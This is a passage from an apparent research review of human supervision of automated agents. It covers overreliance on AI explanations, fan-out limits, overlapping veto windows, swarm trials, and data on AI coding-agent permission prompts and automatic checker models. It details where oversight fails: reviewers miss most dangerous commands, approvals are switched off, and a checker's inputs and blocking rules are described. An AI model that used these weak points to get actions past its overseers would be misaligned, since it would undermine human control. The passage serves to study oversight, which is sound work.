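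Adding reviewers to a majority vote doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. If any one of several supervisors can veto an action, an extra person can only raise the catch rate, though false vetoes also increase. Collecting nine probabilities takes longer than a 20-second window allows, so the correction suits a queue of approvals or a later review better than a live veto.

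### AI cues and countdowns

There is little direct evidence on whether AI cues reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded projects, AI aids have performed worse in use than theory predicts. Low prevalence may be a cause, a hypothesis the project set out to test. AI can also inherit the problem from human labels. When Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the crowd's uncorrected yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition, the classifiers missed 24% of blasts, nearly as many as the labels did.

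A veto alert is a cue that shows the supervisor which action to examine, so she has less to search. Quitting early should therefore do less harm than it does when searching a picture with a dozen objects. But quitting is also easier than in the search experiments, because she doesn't have to press a key.

Rarity can also make people stricter. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the usual tendency to miss rare targets with a tendency to broaden the idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. Feedback may determine which tendency prevails. A supervisor who rarely learns whether her vetoes were right could therefore gradually start stopping harmless transfers rather than missing dangerous ones.

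Most of these experiments used prevalences from 1% to 50%, far above one in a thousand, and few of the tasks had a deadline. The effect probably has the same direction for a veto under a countdown, but its size may differ. Measuring the size directly would be laborious. If a researcher needs about 80 wrong actions under each design to compare two designs reliably, a prevalence of one in a thousand means 80,000 actions per design, or 222 hours of watching with a 10-second veto window.

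## Experiments on whether machine explanations improve human approval

Besides using test alerts and feedback, designers can have the program display its reasons with each alert. The hospital's program might show that the server is sending 30 times its usual volume of data to an address it has never contacted. Designers hope that wrong actions will come with visibly weak reasons, so that the supervisor can spot them.

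### Right and wrong advice counted separately

To test whether explanations improve human approval, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice corresponds to the catch rate, and rejecting right advice to a false veto. Overall accuracy mixes the two. For example, if 20 of 100 proposals are wrong, someone who approves all 100 is 80% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones.

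| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 84% |

Accuracy has improved by four points, yet this person now approves 50% more wrong proposals. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice overreliance.

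### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Most participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

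On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

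Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less. That is encouraging for obvious errors, but a supervisor most needs help with errors she wouldn't notice on her own.

Professionals can also overlook an error that an explanation reveals. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model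 lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says these images showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The evidence of the error was therefore on the screen, but to use it, a clinician had to recognize that bone density was irrelevant and then discount the prediction.

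### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

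The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no notable difference in small and medium ones. Checking a colored line for walls takes much less effort than solving a maze that large, whereas a small maze is easy to solve anyway. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because readers had to trace each step themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so overreliance isn't inevitable.

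In another version of the experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. But software that can recognize an illegal step could reject the path without asking anyone. The result shows that people act on an error once they know about it, and gives little evidence of how well they find errors themselves.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. In such cases the machine can search for the solution and a person can check it. Most explanations instead describe how the machine reached its answer, for example by listing the features that most influenced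 it. That may help an engineer debug the system, but it doesn't show a user whether a particular answer is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the 24 comparisons where the explanation didn't allow verification, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the split is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. An explanation can also let people confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. In a maze, for example, a path that goes through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is faulty, but the exit it chose might still be the right one.

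By this standard, the hospital program's statement about data volume is a poor explanation. It may accurately describe why the program acted, but it doesn't help the supervisor distinguish a backup from a theft, since both can send 30 times the usual volume. A list of the day's scheduled transfers would let the supervisor check, but a program can't provide one without access to the change log. In that case, the most useful thing it could display might be a warning that it hasn't checked the log.

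### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

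These obstacles significantly reduced overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the obstacles also made people follow right suggestions less often. With a veto, people would then block more right actions as well as more wrong ones.

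The delay is a more basic problem, and it was already a drawback of asking for the supervisor's own view first. A 30-second wait is longer than the hospital's entire veto window.

Letting people decide when they need an explanation would save time, but they may not ask for one. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 161 students chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with a program's advice. When the students could choose between a basic and a detailed display of the program's reasoning, they chose the detailed one on only 41% of missions, and 33 of them never did. Having the choice didn't make their use of the advice more accurate. They asked for details more often on missions they considered difficult, but they would have no reason to ask about a wrong action that looks routine.

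Designers could also provide the information without a recommendation. In a similar task, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found signs that people scrutinized extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. However, the information improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation.

### Pooled results

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI provided an explanation did not significantly affect either comparison.

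The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Designers normally automate an action because the machine is faster or more accurate, so many veto windows will fall into the second case. A veto can still be worthwhile in that case, because these averages don't account for how serious each error is.

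A newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

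This might mean that explanations from newer systems are more useful. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People can also beat their unaided performance just by agreeing more often with an AI that outperforms them, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticized. Neither analysis reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so neither can show whether explanations raise catch rates.

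### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but a developer who approves a plan hasn't checked the actions that follow.

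People often accept a model's wrong answers even without a persuasive argument. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and human judgment was most needed. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern.

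*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observed 77 people doing three tasks with a model whose answers contained planted, plausible misinformation. Participants who were misled least tended to read the task carefully first, verify the model's response and then work more independently, while those misled most kept returning to the model's text. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the heavily reliant group often copied whole paragraphs and accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. The careful participants may have been more skilled, so telling others to copy their habits might not help as much as the comparison suggests.

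People accepted wrong answers from language models in these experiments, as they did in the trial where planted errors lowered the scores of doctors with AI training. The experiments didn't compare the same wrong answer with and without a fluent explanation, so they can't show how much the explanation contributed to people's acceptance.

A model could also explain its doubts instead of defending its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that people may find such explanations helpful and compelling. But the clinicians' experience with the biased model is a reason to measure whether these explanations also lead people to reject more wrong answers.

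### Checking before the time runs out

Tatasciore and colleagues came close to testing checkable explanations under a deadline. Their students had 24 or 30 seconds to accept or reject a program's choice between two vehicles, and the program was wrong on 20% of missions. The detailed display showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had factored in. If the program had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

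Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found that the detailed display made people accept right advice more often but didn't significantly help them reject wrong advice. It also made them trust the program more, agree with it more readily and reach correct decisions faster. Being able to check the advice may therefore not be enough, since comparing several symbols with a map still takes effort. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, which used a similar task, showing people more of the program's reasoning even led them to verify its advice less often.

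*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes other experiments with better results, in which more information about the automation helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. The results may differ because some displays made errors easier to spot than others did.

Time pressure also changes how people use explanations. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. People under time pressure followed wrong advice more often if they saw the recommendation and explanation before giving their own answer rather than after. This difference did not appear without time pressure. People who relied too much on the advice in the first half of the session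 also tended to do so in the second half, so a hospital could use test alerts to identify supervisors who follow the program too readily.

Even a useful explanation takes time to read. In the earlier worked example, the supervisor took a median of 6 seconds to decide and recognized 60% of wrong actions when she finished in time. Suppose she reads four words a second and then takes her usual time to decide. The table shows what share of wrong actions she would have to recognize, when she finishes in time, to keep the catch rate she had without the explanation.

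| Veto window | With a 16-word explanation | With a 60-word explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 96% | Impossible |
| 20 seconds | 67% | Impossible |
| 30 seconds | 62% | 83% |

With a 20-second window, a 16-word explanation is worth including if it moderately improves the reviewer's judgment. A 60-word explanation can't be, because the timer would run out on more than half of her decisions before she finished them. This calculation assumes that reading adds to her work, but an explanation could save time by replacing a search, as a list of scheduled transfers would. When the window lasts only seconds, the explanations most likely to help put the deciding fact where she can see and check it at a glance.

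Nobody appears to have tested explanations in a system that acts when a countdown ends unless a supervisor vetoes the action. The closest experiment is *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Seeing more of the program's reasoning improved participants' accuracy overall, but not enough to offset the effect of a shorter deadline. However, participants had to accept or reject each piece of advice, so silence never counted as approval. A direct test would show supervisors the same wrong actions with and without explanations, let each action go ahead when time ran out, and count correct and false vetoes separately.

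## How many automated agents one person can supervise

In most of the experiments so far, people dealt with one piece of advice at a time. Many supervisors watch several automated agents, and while they attend to one, the others continue unsupervised. The number of agents that one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

The basic estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. During one agent's neglect time, the person can attend to NT/IT others, so

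fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each agent can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five. By the time she finishes with the fifth, the first needs her again.

This assumes that agents never need help at the same moment and that she always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions by adding waiting time (WT):

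fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, one person can handle only three.

A drone waits when its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in their four-drone experiment at MIT. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Solving a problem took 82 seconds on average.

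Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity in the busy session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the design. The reduction was 36% for execute-unless-vetoed, where the computer did the firing, so the delays presumably came from other problems, such as a drone flying into a threat area. Taking routine work away from operators therefore didn't ensure that they noticed the remaining problems.

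These percentages are rough, partly because the experiment was small. Cummings and Mitchell also counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone needed help and she was doing nothing, which could include time she spent thinking. The formula treats all waiting as time lost to the operator, although a drone in a queue is waiting because she is working on another. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. In earlier simulations that they cite, the number of aircraft one person could control ranged from 1 to 12.

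### Overlapping veto windows

In the fan-out formula, an agent that needs attention performs poorly until somebody helps it, but an agent with a veto window acts if the supervisor doesn't respond before the window closes.

Suppose an organization busier than the hospital has ten security agents. Each opens a veto window every two minutes on average, and each window takes eight seconds of the supervisor's attention. She is busy for 80 of every 120 seconds, or 67% of the time. Fifteen agents would fill her time completely, the same number the basic formula gives (112/8 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should supervise at most ten agents.

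Ten agents are still too many if she has to check every action. If the agents took strict turns, a window would open every 12 seconds, and she would finish each check four seconds before the next window opened. But independent agents open their windows at random moments. If three 20-second windows open within three seconds, she reaches the last one with at most seven seconds left, and she needs eight. Quiet periods don't make up for this, because she can't check an action before an agent announces it or veto it after its window closes.

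A standard queueing calculation shows how often this would happen. It assumes the supervisor notices every alert immediately, handles alerts in order, needs exactly eight seconds for each and skips any alert whose veto window has less than eight seconds left.

| Agents | Share of her time they demand | 10-second windows that expire unseen | 20-second windows that expire unseen | 30-second windows that expire unseen |
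|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 67% | 34% | 10% | 3% |
| 15 | 100% | 44% | 21% | 14% |

With ten agents and 20-second windows, about 30 of the 300 actions an hour would go ahead without anyone looking at them. If the supervisor recognizes 60% of the wrong actions she examines, her overall catch rate falls to 54%. It falls much further with 10-second windows, because she has to start reviewing each action within two seconds.

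Alerts with a common cause are harder to handle than random ones because they can arrive all at once. If a network fault made ten agents open 20-second veto windows at the same moment, a supervisor who needs 8 seconds per alert would take 80 seconds to get through them all. She could deal with only two before the other eight expired.

One remedy is to start each timer only when the supervisor is free to review the alert. No window would expire while she was busy with another alert, but the actions would take longer. With ten agents, an alert would wait 8 seconds on average for its turn. With 14 agents it would wait 56 seconds, and with 15 the queue would keep growing. Such delays might be acceptable for software updates, but not for stopping a theft of patient records.

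Eight seconds may also be optimistic for someone who keeps switching between agents, because each time she has to recall what the agent was doing before she can judge its next action. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, but couldn't separate the time it takes from the rest of the interaction time. A supervisor rarely has to do it with one agent, but may have to at nearly every alert with ten.

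### What overloaded operators do

A supervisor with too many agents could deliberately neglect some and look after the rest properly, but most people in one experiment didn't. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. To help a robot pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a video feed. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

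The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with the size of the team. Scores were therefore best with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have done as well as people with six by leaving two outside, but only three of them used fewer robots than they had. The rest tended to send in too many at the start. In the last minute they rushed to order robots out without objects, and often ran out of time.

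Crandall and colleagues also tested software that worked out which robot the operator should attend to next. They concluded that the software should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation could make its model inaccurate.

If supervisors with veto windows behave the same way, they will try to answer every alert instead of concentrating on the actions that could do the most harm. A designer could help by displaying those actions first. The missions were also too short to show the kind of fatigue that Turan simulated, which would further reduce the number of agents one person can supervise over a full shift.

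The number of agents can also change during a shift. For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its color. Compared with when the swarm stayed the same size from one clip to the next, people were less accurate when it had grown by 8 or 12 drones and more accurate when it had shrunk by 8 or 12.

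Changing the swarm size by two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. But after a small reduction, viewers tended to report at least as much workload as if the swarm had stayed the same size. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight agents may therefore do worse at first than someone who has had them all along, and handing back one or two may bring little immediate relief. The evidence is modest, since the viewers only had to spot a missing drone, and software could often do that for them.

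### The DARPA swarm trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried much higher numbers. Its OFFSET program held six field exercises in which teams sent swarms of drones and ground robots into mock towns on military bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

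Two people took turns as commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots on a three-dimensional map. On the main days of the study they had 81 to 93 physical robots and at least 30 simulated ones. An algorithm used data from body sensors and a microphone to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates as overload, which is about half an hour out of 17 hours.

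The commanders launched parts of a plan prepared before the mission, or chose a "play", such as surveying a building, rather than steering individual robots. Software could pick the robots to carry out the play. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback. She says one person can supervise so many robots because they solve their own problems, for example by calling in a replacement when a battery runs low, and don't need attention even every ten minutes. In the fan-out formula, these robots have a very long neglect time. If each of 100 robots could work alone for ten minutes, the commander would have about six seconds for each.

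The trial provides much less evidence about oversight. Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload, but not how many of the robots' mistakes the commanders noticed. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. They also couldn't use an eye tracker with the headset, so the figures for visual workload, probably a large part of the job, came from a model instead of measurements.

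The commander also had help from people who swapped batteries, ran the software that sent out the commands and watched the robots for safety. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from a team in the same program, lists five human roles. In that paper, the commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan but didn't command the swarm directly. An operator, a health engineer and field staff did other parts of the work.

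The low average also doesn't show when the overload occurred. Adams describes peaks of three to five minutes, typically in stressful situations such as a day of strong winds. A peak of that length could contain 9 to 15 consecutive veto windows of 20 seconds. Strong winds may also cause the machines to make more mistakes, so the supervisor could be overloaded just when the machines most need checking.

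### Drone delivery and driverless cars

Drone delivery companies want each operator to supervise many drones because they can't make money if every flight needs its own pilot. According to Sacra's investor summary *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), the delivery company Manna describes one remote operator supervising up to 20 drones. Adams says companies would like one person to be responsible for 100 or more.

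*Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* (Blanks) explains how one pilot at the delivery company Wing oversees many flights across entire service areas. The drones plan and fly their own routes and check their own condition. The pilots monitor the weather, other air traffic and the state of the system, and respond to alerts. They have no joystick and see no live pictures from the drones, so they can catch problems that the software flags or their displays show, but not one that only a camera would show.

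Some of the numbers that US regulators have approved are lower. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing (2025) lets a pilot operate more than one small drone at once. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) lets one pilot fly up to three crop-spraying drones, each weighing over 55 pounds, without a separate observer. The pilot must keep them in sight, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024).

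*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a general US rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Under the proposed rule, the FAA would assess each plan to fly multiple drones individually, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* adds that companies would need operations supervisors, who are responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights.

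The ratio also depends on what happens when the person is late. Suppose a driverless car needs 30 seconds of remote help every half hour and can stop safely while it waits. By the basic formula, one person could supervise 61 cars. If requests came at random, that many cars would cause long queues, so a sensible company would assign fewer, but a late answer would only delay a passenger. If the cars instead carried out their plans unless someone vetoed them within 20 seconds, the same person couldn't finish even one 30-second check in time. A ratio that works for machines that stop and ask is therefore a poor guide to how many veto windows a person can cover.

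### Running agents and checking them

The number of agents a person can run may be very different from the number she can check. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found a similar gap when they tested experienced military drone operators. One operator could monitor the technical condition of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three.

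The higher number depended on automation and a better display. At first, five operators each supervised five drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. They took about five minutes per drone, so a full round would take 25 minutes, and a fault could go unnoticed for most of that time. Porat and colleagues then redesigned the form to mark faults in orange and red.

A reading outside its normal range is easy to flag in this way. A drone that is working perfectly but watching the wrong building is harder to flag, because someone has to understand the mission to notice the mistake. The hospital supervisor's decision about a backup is closer to the drone problem, so the limit of three may be a better guide for her than the limit of 15. Porat and colleagues also found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles, except when the tasks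 were similar or the areas overlapped.

A developer can start an AI coding agent on a task in seconds but may then need many minutes to check the result. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the website of the AI model Claude, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He is a satisfied customer quoted on the vendor's own site, so his habits may not be typical.

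His sessions use software that screens each action and blocks those that look harmful, so the agent rarely has to ask for permission. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. In the example at the start of this section, multiplying neglect time by nine would raise the fan-out from 5 agents to 37, but the supervisor couldn't read their work any faster.

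The engineer seems to recognize the difference. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns off the automatic mode and reads each review before it goes out. He also describes an agent that worked unsupervised from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes, which somebody still has to check.

In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who recognized a silent defect took about 11 minutes per task, including repairs. At that pace, one person can get through five or six short tasks an hour, however many agents produced them. Four agents that each finish a task every 15 minutes would produce 16 an hour, nearly three times as many as one person could check.

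## Usage records from AI coding agents: what people approve, block and interrupt

AI coding agents run commands on developers' computers, and somebody has to decide which ones to allow, because some can delete files, publish passwords or change a live database. The companies that make the agents keep records of these decisions. The records cover far more people than any experiment and show how developers supervise agents in their own work.

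### Permission prompts and automatic checkers

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Its permission prompt, a form of approve-to-execute, shows the proposed action and waits, with no time limit, for a yes or a no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which users scrutinize requests less after seeing many of them, almost all harmless.

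In "auto mode", a second AI model, the checker, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without review. Most other actions go to the checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't sway the checker toward a bad decision. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over approving or blocking actions.

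Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI introduced a similar checker for its agent, Codex, in April. Users of either checker are mostly on the loop rather than in the loop, since they can interrupt the agent but no longer have to approve each step.

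### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

A 97% approval rate alone can't show that users approve commands without reading them. If users want 97% of the commands, careful readers will approve 97% of them. Similarly, Anthropic's checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions, but its high approval rate doesn't mean it wasn't examining them.

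People have several reasons to examine a plan more closely than a permission prompt. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and involves choices developers usually have opinions about, such as which approach to take. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and shows a command whose effects may be hard to work out, and refusing it delays the task. But developers may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans. It does show that people are willing to refuse an agent when they understand what it proposes.

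How people avoid prompts is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", although such a command can do almost anything. A company may therefore believe that a human approves every risky action when its staff have switched off most of the approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly notes that when people give approvals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the official policy allows.

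### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

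The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, which gives the rest of this table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's stayed flat. Even the early rate is below the minimum in Turan's simulation, where an exhausted reviewer still caught 20% of dangerous actions. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, and observers tend to miss rare targets, such as a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

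The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so they added little even as a backup. Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. A result as low as six would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming that the 1,053 cases are independent of one another. People and the checker therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because the danger was hard to see in the text.

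In ordinary use, the added protection would be very small. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who reviewed everything the checker allowed would catch one extra dangerous command in about 175,000. She might catch even fewer if she knew the checker had already approved each command, because the testers decided without that reassurance.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify changing its default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have read commands less carefully than a developer whose own database could be deleted, although they knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be careful. Using clearly dangerous commands probably favored the checker, which looks for destructive and irreversible actions.

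More importantly, Anthropic gives no false-veto rate for the testers. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all prompts that users reject in ordinary work, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the supervisor in the earlier worked example. If they rejected fewer, they were better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones than the catch rate suggests, but needed very strong evidence before rejecting one.

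Anthropic's records of real sessions support the same conclusion more weakly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if the agents were no safer.

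### Would a veto do better?

The testers were asked for approval with no time limit, rather than given a veto window. Their chance of finishing in time in the earlier formula was therefore 100%, and the 13.6% catch rate reflects only their judgment. If they had faced a countdown and finished 80% of their decisions before it ended, their catch rate would have dropped to about 11%.

The argument for a veto is that approval prompts cause part of the problem. The agent can't continue until the user clicks yes, so clicking becomes a way to get back to work. With a veto, she could ignore harmless commands and save her attention for anything that looked odd. But she would no longer have to look at the screen, and every command she missed would run.

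A countdown on every command would therefore probably do worse than a prompt on every command, although the result for prompts, at 13.6%, can't fall much further. A veto might be more useful if it covered only the few actions that the checker couldn't classify with confidence. The user would see fewer alerts, and a larger share of them would matter. Each alert would have to include a warning about the checker's uncertainty, because without one the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked.

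### What experienced users do

Many experienced users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

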